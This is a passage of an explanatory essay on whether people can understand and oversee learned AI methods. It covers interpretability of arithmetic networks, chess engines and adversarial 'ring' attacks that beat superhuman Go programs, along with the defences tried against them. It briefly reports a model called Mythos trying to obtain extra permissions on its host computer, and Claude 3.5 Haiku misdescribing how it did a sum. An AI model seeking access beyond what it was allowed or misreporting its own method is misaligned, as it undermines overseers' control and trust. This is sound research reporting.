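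The results conflict less than they seem to, because one group studied the hidden units and the other studied the final scores. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had already found that Pizza networks use extra frequencies, each twice one of the main frequencies. These compensate for the weak cases and make the networks' scores look more like a Clock's. Both sides agree that the networks put numbers on circles, but researchers have been arguing since 2023 about the intermediate steps of a network that only adds, so an overseer should not expect a quick consensus about a larger one.

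### Grading an explanation by its proof

The network's accuracy can be proved without understanding its method. A computer can run all 12,769 pairs of numbers through the network and compare its answers with the correct ones. This is practical because the specification is a single line and the range of inputs is small. But as inputs grow, the number of cases soon becomes too large to check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether understanding a network lets people prove things about it with less work. If it does, the length of the proof measures how well they understand the network.

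Gross and colleagues used a different task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running one trained network on all of them takes around 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. Their attention falls mostly on the largest number, which is then copied to the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Using part of this knowledge, they needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The proof took about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

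Shortening the proof further weakened its guarantee. A version that relied on more of the explanation took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2 percent accuracy. The networks were just as accurate, but the explanation was slightly inexact, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network contains a hundred small errors of 0.01 each. If they are independent and as likely to push one way as the other, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that cannot rule out all of them pushing the same way has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel out. If they are right, short proofs will be hard to find for deep networks even when people understand most of what those networks do.

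*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any mechanistic explanation, since more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs. This standard exposed a gap in the explanation of modular addition. Yip and colleagues pointed out that earlier researchers had described what went into the hidden units and what came out, but had treated the step between as a black box. Checking every input showed that the step worked but did not explain how it worked.

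Yip and colleagues explain the Pizza networks by saying that the hidden units estimate an area under a curve. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle, and the rectangles for a given frequency add up to roughly ⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is the Clock score times a constant. Yip and colleagues could then bound the error of this step from the widths of the rectangles, without running every pair through the network. They found the same pattern in another 150 networks. Understanding how the networks worked meant that a certificate took less computation, whereas the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis did not rely on understanding.

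### Arithmetic in language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two paths, but described its method as carrying the one. Anthropic's explanation in 2025 was that the model had learned to describe arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn its own way of doing the sums during training.

Both methods give 95, so checking the answer would not have exposed the model's false account of its method. But the methods can fail for different reasons. If the estimating path gave 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too small. Someone who believed the model's account would blame a forgotten carry and look for a part of the network that doesn't exist.

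Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the circle again in three other medium-sized models, stretched into a helix, like a spiral staircase. If ten steps made one full turn, 12 and 22 would be at the same angle but at different heights, so the angle would give the last digit and the height would give the size. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices of two numbers by a version of the Clock method, and tested this by altering values inside the models and observing the effect.

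This is encouraging because a method from a toy network helped explain models that nobody built to do modular arithmetic. But adding two numbers is a very small part of what a language model does, and researchers knew what kind of pattern to look for.

### Whether decoding scales up

Nanda and colleagues warned in 2023 that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more mechanisms for harder tasks. Even finding the parts to study was difficult, because a network's hidden units, usually called neurons, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

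Researchers therefore trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to translate the neurons' activity into a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, this method raised great hopes in 2023 but disappointed people over the next two years. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that had seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

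Researchers can know what a feature represents without knowing what it does. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's researchers noticed that features for security risks were active when the model Mythos took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to get more permissions on the computer it was running on. When they suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the features had been helping to restrain it.

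Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms short enough for a person to follow was misguided, because a system complicated enough to be useful is unlikely to reduce to one. Some recent work suggests otherwise. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that plain neurons give explanations as compact as those from sparse autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

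In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped describe the cat-and-car kind of neuron years earlier, now thinks the field misread that evidence. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs separately. Counted this way, roughly 90 percent of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures make sense given how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

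Cammarata's colleagues tested the idea more formally on another model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage or to random text. This tests comprehension, although telling a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy. A harder test simulated a neuron's activity word by word from its description, which recovered 73 percent of the recoverable performance after the neuron was switched off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed.

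In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to the output. They found a neuron making two unrelated contributions at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is the same although the subjects are unrelated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an overseer would still do better to use a classifier for that job, even though its own workings may be opaque.

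The most direct reply to Goodfire came from the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a short report on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had shown that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activity they measured at each step raised their model's loss by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai examined how many neurons each model needs to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

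This is consistent with the finding that most neurons have one job, but it shows that knowing those jobs explains little about the computation as a whole. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 286,000 neurons would need about 800 hours to get through a single token. Similarly, anyone who knew Lean could read every line of the Riemann proof, but nobody could follow the argument until people and AI had rewritten it. Researchers lack a comparable way to compress a language model's hundreds of thousands of readable parts into a readable whole, and structureless noise may limit how far compression can go.

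The parts may also combine in unexpected ways. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes experiments with steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. One vector produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Two vectors that each worked for one task steered the model towards an unrelated third task when added together. These results show that knowing what each part does alone is not always enough to predict what they do together, but Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they are not evidence that a model's own neurons do the same.

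The modular-addition network remains good evidence against one inference that Hankins's argument invites, because people could follow its method once they had found it, even though nobody had designed it and nobody could understand it from the raw weights alone. It is weaker evidence about large systems, because the researchers chose a task with exact answers and well-known mathematics, and trained the network only on that. A program that sorts hospital patients may have learned hundreds of small regularities with no underlying formula, in which case even a perfect explanation could be too long to use.

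## Chess programs whose ideas were taught to grandmasters

Chess endgame tables are an example of correct behaviour for which nobody has found an underlying formula. A table lists every position that can arise with a few given pieces, the result if both sides play perfectly, and the number of moves it takes. Computers calculate these tables from the rules of chess without any training, so the tables are not a learned method. Every move in them is right, but many make no sense even to grandmasters, the highest rank of player. This makes the tables a useful comparison for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess for itself and whose ideas researchers have tried to teach to people.

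### Tables built backwards from checkmate

A computer builds an endgame table by starting from finished games and working backwards. Take White's king and queen against Black's lone king. The board is symmetrical, so the program needs to consider only ten squares for the Black king. White's king then has at most 60 squares and the queen at most 62, which gives 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, minus several hundred that are illegal or duplicates. The program then works like this:

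1. It marks every position in which Black is already checkmated.
2. It marks every position in which White can give checkmate on the next move.
3. It marks every position in which Black has to move and every legal move allows White to give checkmate. Black's king may have a choice of two squares, for example, with White's queen able to give mate on either.
4. It goes on alternating between White's moves and Black's, one step further from mate each time, until a round adds nothing new.

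Any position still unmarked is a draw. With a king and queen, White never needs more than ten moves.

A second program can check the finished table by comparing neighbouring entries. If the table gives White a mate in 30, White must have a move after which Black can last only 29 more moves, and no move that wins faster. The check needs only the rules of chess, so people can be certain that a move is right even if the only reason they know for it is the number of moves left until mate.

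Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty, and there are about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes how a volunteer, Bojun Guo, spent five months generating a full set on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory. A person reading one position a second would need about 13 million years to get through them all.

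The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves, while a typical tournament game lasts about 40. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes endgame tablebases, thinks the 549 figure is slightly inflated because White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves and the hard part begins only then (ChessBase, *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, 2022). He prefers to count the moves until a capture, a promotion or mate. By that count the seven-piece record is 517, and the longest win he found among eight-piece endings without pawns is 584. Many people had expected the eight-piece record to exceed 1,000. In an ordinary tournament, the losing side could escape all of these losses by claiming a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

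Tim Krabbé, a Dutch writer who collects chess curiosities, played through a 262-move win in 2000 and concluded that a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He compared it to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian". When the 549-move win came out, he estimated that he would never understand at least 1,000 of its 1,097 individual moves, counting both sides. He picked five positions from it, a hundred moves apart, and could see no progress from one to the next. Guy Haworth of the University of Reading, who catalogues such records, was more hopeful that somebody might explain such wins using chess principles, but Krabbé doubted it.

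People have learned from shorter wins. In the late 1970s the American champion Walter Browne played a queen against a rook whose moves came from Ken Thompson's endgame table. The position was a win in 31 moves, but Browne couldn't manage it in 50. He studied the ending and, in a second game, captured the rook on the fiftieth move. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a knight could hold out against two bishops in a certain defensive position, but the tables showed that the bishops generally win, in 78 moves at most. The English grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on what he found in the tables. So some of this perfect play has reasons that people can use, although nobody knows how much.

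### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position and predicts the result of the game. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. Training adjusts the network to predict what the search chose and who won. AlphaZero beat the best programs of the previous generation, which relied on chess knowledge that people had written into them.

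McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human-defined chess concepts inside the network. They tried to predict each concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. This worked for many concepts, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Most of them became detectable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the piece counts alone, and the resulting piece values were close to those that beginners learn.

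But most of the patterns they extracted from the later layers remained unexplained. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". That may be too strong, since searching for ideas people already have doesn't test whether people could learn the others. Testing that required extracting an unfamiliar idea and trying to teach it.

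### Extracting a concept before knowing what it is

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports teaching grandmasters thirteen ideas from the chess program. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and represents it as a direction in the network's internal activity. The direction is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

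The researchers first looked for layers that might contain something new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games through the network, then the same number from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions needed to describe the network's activity for each set. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games needed 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, a gap of about 5 percent. In the layer that chooses moves, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544, a gap of about 3.5 percent. Two layers in between showed almost no difference. The gaps are modest, and an extra direction isn't necessarily an extra idea, but the researchers used the comparison to decide where to search.

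For positions, they used ones where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61 percent against the other, so the disagreements probably involved things that AlphaZero learned late. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines that its search had considered. They then looked for a direction v that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step:

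v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

z⁺ is the layer's activity at one step of the preferred line, and z⁻ is its activity at the same step of an inferior one. Suppose a layer had only three units, with activity (3, 1, 4) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 5) in the other. The direction (1, 0, 0) passes because it gives the preferred line the higher score, 3 against 1, while (0, 0, 1) fails because it gives 4 against 5. Layer 19 has 16,384 units, and many directions would pass. The method chooses the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero. For plans to avoid something, it reverses the inequality.

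Many of the candidate directions represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another program could learn each concept from examples. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games to measure how much any good examples would help. Students taught with the concept's positions learned faster. In fifty passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

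The remaining test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns came closer for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that were left. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would remain.

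The novelty test shows only that grandmasters use a concept, as the network represents it, less in their games than AlphaZero does. Some players may already have thought of it. In one of the published puzzles, the obvious move brings White's bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreats it to the central square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This looks like a bad trade, because players normally count a queen as worth 9 and the two smaller pieces as 6 together. It works because the pawn that chased the bishop no longer protects Black's king properly. If that pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster who saw this puzzle missed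 the plan.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

All four players in the experiment were current or former world champions. Each was tested on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two players shared a concept. They first attempted the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

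| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25 percent of the puzzles before study and 47 percent afterwards. The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which doesn't match a score of 7 out of 15. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that this player improved from 38 to 44 percent, which matches a score of 7 out of 16. The difference is one puzzle and has little effect on the results.

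Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

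The cause of the gain is also uncertain, because the experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions or simply attempted both sets of puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study stage may have primed players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players of this standard, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. But the student programs they taught with a concept's positions also got better at random positions, which gives some reason for concern. Because the puzzles were ordered at random, the later ones may also have been easier for some players. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right given that it had only four participants.

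The method also did not describe any concept in words. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and warned that these might miss part of the idea. For the concept with the bishop and the queen sacrifice, they acknowledged that it may not be clear what its puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied it still improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. The players called some of AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and others "not natural", and could often discuss why a particular move worked.

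A player who finds AlphaZero's move in a new position has learned to predict the program to some extent, but an overseer needs to understand more than that. Nobody asked the players where the concept would stop working, and an answer that matches AlphaZero's is wrong whenever AlphaZero is. Still, if at least some of the players' improvement came from the concepts, people can learn parts of a machine-learned method that nobody had been able to put into words.

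### Whether anything is beyond people in principle

Hankins's argument began with the claim that the methods are beyond human understanding in principle. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. A universal computer with enough time and memory can run any program that another computer can run, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. A superior mind could therefore be faster than a human one or hold more at once, but people can make up both differences by building machines. Deutsch adds a second premise, that people are "universal explainers", able to create explanations on any subject. It follows that people can understand anything that any other being can.

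The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone could work through the table for king and queen by hand, without error, and never notice that White wins by driving Black's king to the edge. So a person can follow a program without understanding what it does, and Deutsch doesn't claim otherwise. He defends the universality of explanation mainly by arguing that a limit set by human biology would be arbitrary, and that everything beyond it would be as good as supernatural to us. That is a reason to keep looking for explanations, but it doesn't prove that people will always be able to find or grasp them.

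Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn start from biology instead. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. He argued that the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from limited examples also makes other things hard or impossible to learn. He later gave the example of rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. In 1989 McGinn defined a mind as *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property. His example was whatever property connects the brain to consciousness. If human minds are evolved organs like those of other animals, and every other animal's mind is closed to something, then human minds probably are too.

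Defenders of Deutsch can reply that humans, unlike rats, have writing, teachers and computers, which may have removed the limits that other animals face. The comparison with rats can't settle whether they did. Cognitive closure is also almost impossible to identify from the inside, because a person who will never understand something has the same experience as one who hasn't understood it yet.

The endgame tables give little support to closure. A move wins because each of Black's replies allows another winning move, and so on down to checkmate. A beginner knows every term in that explanation. People can't hold all the branches in mind, but there is no sign that they lack a concept. Nobody has any evidence of an unfamiliar concept that would make Krabbé's five positions fall into an obvious order, though one may exist, and it may be one that no human could form.

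AlphaZero is a better test case, because its network is far too small to store the positions it meets and must rely on generalisations. If people could not grasp some of these, no number of examples would help a grandmaster learn them. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve are weak evidence of such a limit, because there were only four puzzles before study and four after, and study time was limited. The eight successes are also weak evidence against it, because the filters kept only concepts that another program could learn quickly. The thousands of rejected directions might have included something unteachable, but most of them could equally have been trivial. A concept that one version of AlphaZero can teach to another might still be incomprehensible to people, since the two versions share a design and differ only in training.

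A middle position is that people have all the concepts they need, but some truths have no short explanation. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin argued that some mathematical facts are true for no reason simpler than themselves, so any proof of one has to assume about as much as it proves. If a learned method were like that, the obstacle to understanding it would be the length of its explanation, which no clever idea could shorten.

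This position needs a correction before it fits the tables, which are not irreducible in Chaitin's sense. The rules of chess and the backwards procedure would fit on a few pages and together determine all 424 trillion entries, but working the entries out takes a long time. The physicist Charles Bennett called this property logical depth: an object is deep if even its shortest descriptions need a very long computation to produce it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no general shortcut exists for chess on larger and larger boards with more and more pieces, because any method that decides every position must take exponentially more time as the board grows. Their theorem does not apply to a particular seven-piece ending on an ordinary board, where the principles Haworth hoped for could still be found.

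Deutsch could accept all this, because he allows unlimited time and memory, and someone with 13 million years could check the tables entry by entry. If the moves have no further explanation, then people aren't failing to understand one. Humphreys dismissed such unlimited allowances as fantasy and would still call the tables opaque. An overseer who has to decide this year is in the position he describes, because it makes no practical difference to them whether an explanation is impossible for humans or would take longer than the species has existed.

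People can trust a move they don't understand if there is another way to verify it. In an endgame, every move can be checked against the table, so nobody needs to understand the 549-move win to trust it. Full chess has no such table, so trust in AlphaZero's queen sacrifice rests on its search and its record of winning. A winning record is weaker evidence than a table, since Go programs had equally impressive records when researchers found a simple way to beat them.

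## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

By 2022 the best Go programs were far stronger than any human player. ELF OpenGo had won all twenty of its games against four of the world's top thirty professionals, and KataGo was stronger still. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and using it to analyse their games since David Wu released it in 2019. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described a program that beat KataGo almost every time but lost to beginners.

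### Stones, liberties and living groups

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. At the end, each player counts their stones and the empty points they surround.

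A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Usually such a group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberties while the other stays open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is dead. Good players often leave dead groups on the board, because capturing them wastes moves.

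### How KataGo chooses a move

Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses its moves by combining a network with a search. The search explores possible continuations one position at a time. When it is KataGo's turn in a continuation, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the network's estimate of the chance of winning, averaged over the positions explored after move c, and P(c) is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of positions explored from the current one (counting itself), n(c) is the number explored after move c, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. A move with an average of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 60 explored positions scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.68. A move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 9 explored positions scores 0.50 + 0.3 ×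 10/10 = 0.80, so the search explores this second move next.

The search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it does so by averaging the same network's ratings. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, it will probably make the same mistake in the positions that follow, until the search reaches the capture. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without any search, and better than any human once it explores more than about 128 positions per move.

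### Training a program to beat one opponent

The attacking program trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run any position through that network but had no access to the network's weights. The attacker's own weights started out random, so it would have lost every game against the finished KataGo. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

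The attacker's first trick exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. The attacker left stray stones in KataGo's territory that a human would have treated as dead. KataGo passed, but under the computer rules the stray stones still counted, and the attacker won. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a hand-written rule against passing too early, after which the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule introduced another weakness, because in some positions passing is the only safe move.

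They then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo. It took about a million games and 14 percent of the computing that KataGo's own training had used. These are its results against KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

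A search of 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo five positions from games it had lost and let it search a billion positions from each. It still chose a losing move every time.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but it was otherwise a poor player. It earned a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and it lost to one of the researchers, who was a novice.

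### The ring

The new attacker won by getting KataGo to build a ring, a group of stones that loops round and joins itself. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones gradually formed a ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved its stones with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

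In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then dropped sharply, often just one move before the capture, when it was generally too late. In a sample of games in which KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, its last chance to win came about eight moves before the capture on average.

An overseer who watched only KataGo's estimate would have had no warning of the failure, but one who could read the board would have had more than a hundred moves to notice the attacker closing in. The attacker's own estimates changed much more gradually than KataGo's, so a network can detect the danger earlier than KataGo did.

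Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. The same trick kept working because KataGo's weights do not change between games, whereas a person who had lost one ring would presumably watch for the next.

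Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a program by other developers, and people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Failures can therefore be correlated across separate projects as well as across copies of one program. Mathematicians guarded against a fault in one proof checker by running several written by different people, but a second Go program would have been a poor check on KataGo because the leading programs shared the flaw.

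### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 Wu began using positions with rings, many of which he had prepared by hand, to start about 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games. By May 2023 the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new KataGo without search, and none of 400 with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still won by capturing rings, though it built them differently.

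Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's retraining, which had continued. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program, which they built around a transformer because the vulnerable programs all used, or probably used, a different design called a convolutional network.

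| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used rings. The attackers of KataGo needed between 9 and 26 percent of the computing used to train the program they beat. The transformer program's attacker used more computing than the program itself, because the program had received little training. The program still played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

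The defences did help. Two attackers that had beaten the December 2023 KataGo won almost no games against the May 2024 version, because Wu had added their positions to its training. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. However, that defended KataGo was worse at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of games to the undefended version it started from.

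One attacker found a trick that does not need a ring. It set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. A beginner could avoid the trick by not offering the stones. The attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it won less often against deeper search.

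Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think that KataGo might become safe after training on enough different attacks, but somebody has to find those attacks first.

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two network designs and cut a ring attack's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. According to *ResTNet* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, this figure comes from 24 games against the existing ring attacker. Tseng's defended programs had also done well against existing attackers and then lost to new ones.

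Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a fighting game. Two such methods made programs harder to exploit, but a program trained to exploit them still beat each one more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by playing defensively and landing well-timed low kicks. Fighting games differ from Go, so population training might work better in Go.

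### What was wrong inside the network

Wu's explanation is that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information along it from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those liberties. It might then rate a ring with four liberties as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

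Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside KataGo by comparing pairs of positions in which changing the colour of a stone or two completed or broke a ring. The change had almost no effect on the score and none on the best move or on which groups were alive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In the 26th of the network's roughly 40 layers, two or three sets of units responded strongly to the difference. These units showed no unusual response in a control pair where neither position had a complete ring. Wu's retraining had changed the same units.

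This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network double-counts liberties. Wang and colleagues suspect that the trouble starts in earlier layers and only becomes obvious in the 26th. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from hand-written code, so any double counting must happen despite those inputs. Nobody has worked out the faulty calculation the way Nanda and colleagues worked out modular addition.

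Wu also suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, which could favour a local method that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so the 78 percent win rate against Tseng's transformer program counts heavily against this explanation. The design may still contribute, since the combined network did better and a much deeper transformer might too.

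Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that tries to build rings, and rings are also rare in normal games. But a lack of examples can't fully explain the weakness, because KataGo stayed vulnerable after training on many rings. It learned to handle rings like those in its training but failed on variations that a human would treat as the same problem.

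People therefore understand the failure much better than its cause. Anyone who knows the rules can learn to recognise a threatened ring and save it, usually by capturing the group inside. But Wu could not add this knowledge directly to KataGo's weights. Hankins argued that people cannot rule out failure unless they understand a method. KataGo's failure supports his argument, but understanding a failure may still not be enough to repair it.

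### A flaw that ordinary games hid

Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the flaw earlier, despite three years of public use and more than 50 million training games. If KataGo's method is claimed to work in every legal game of Go, it was never sound, though it worked well enough against people who didn't know the trick that nobody noticed the flaw.

A track record depends on who the opponents were. Suppose a fatal ring came up in one ordinary game out of 100,000. Someone who played KataGo ten times a day would see it lose this way about once every 27 years, and would probably dismiss the loss as a freak position. An opponent searching for weaknesses can create such a ring in every game. More ordinary games would make the record look better without making KataGo any safer against that opponent.

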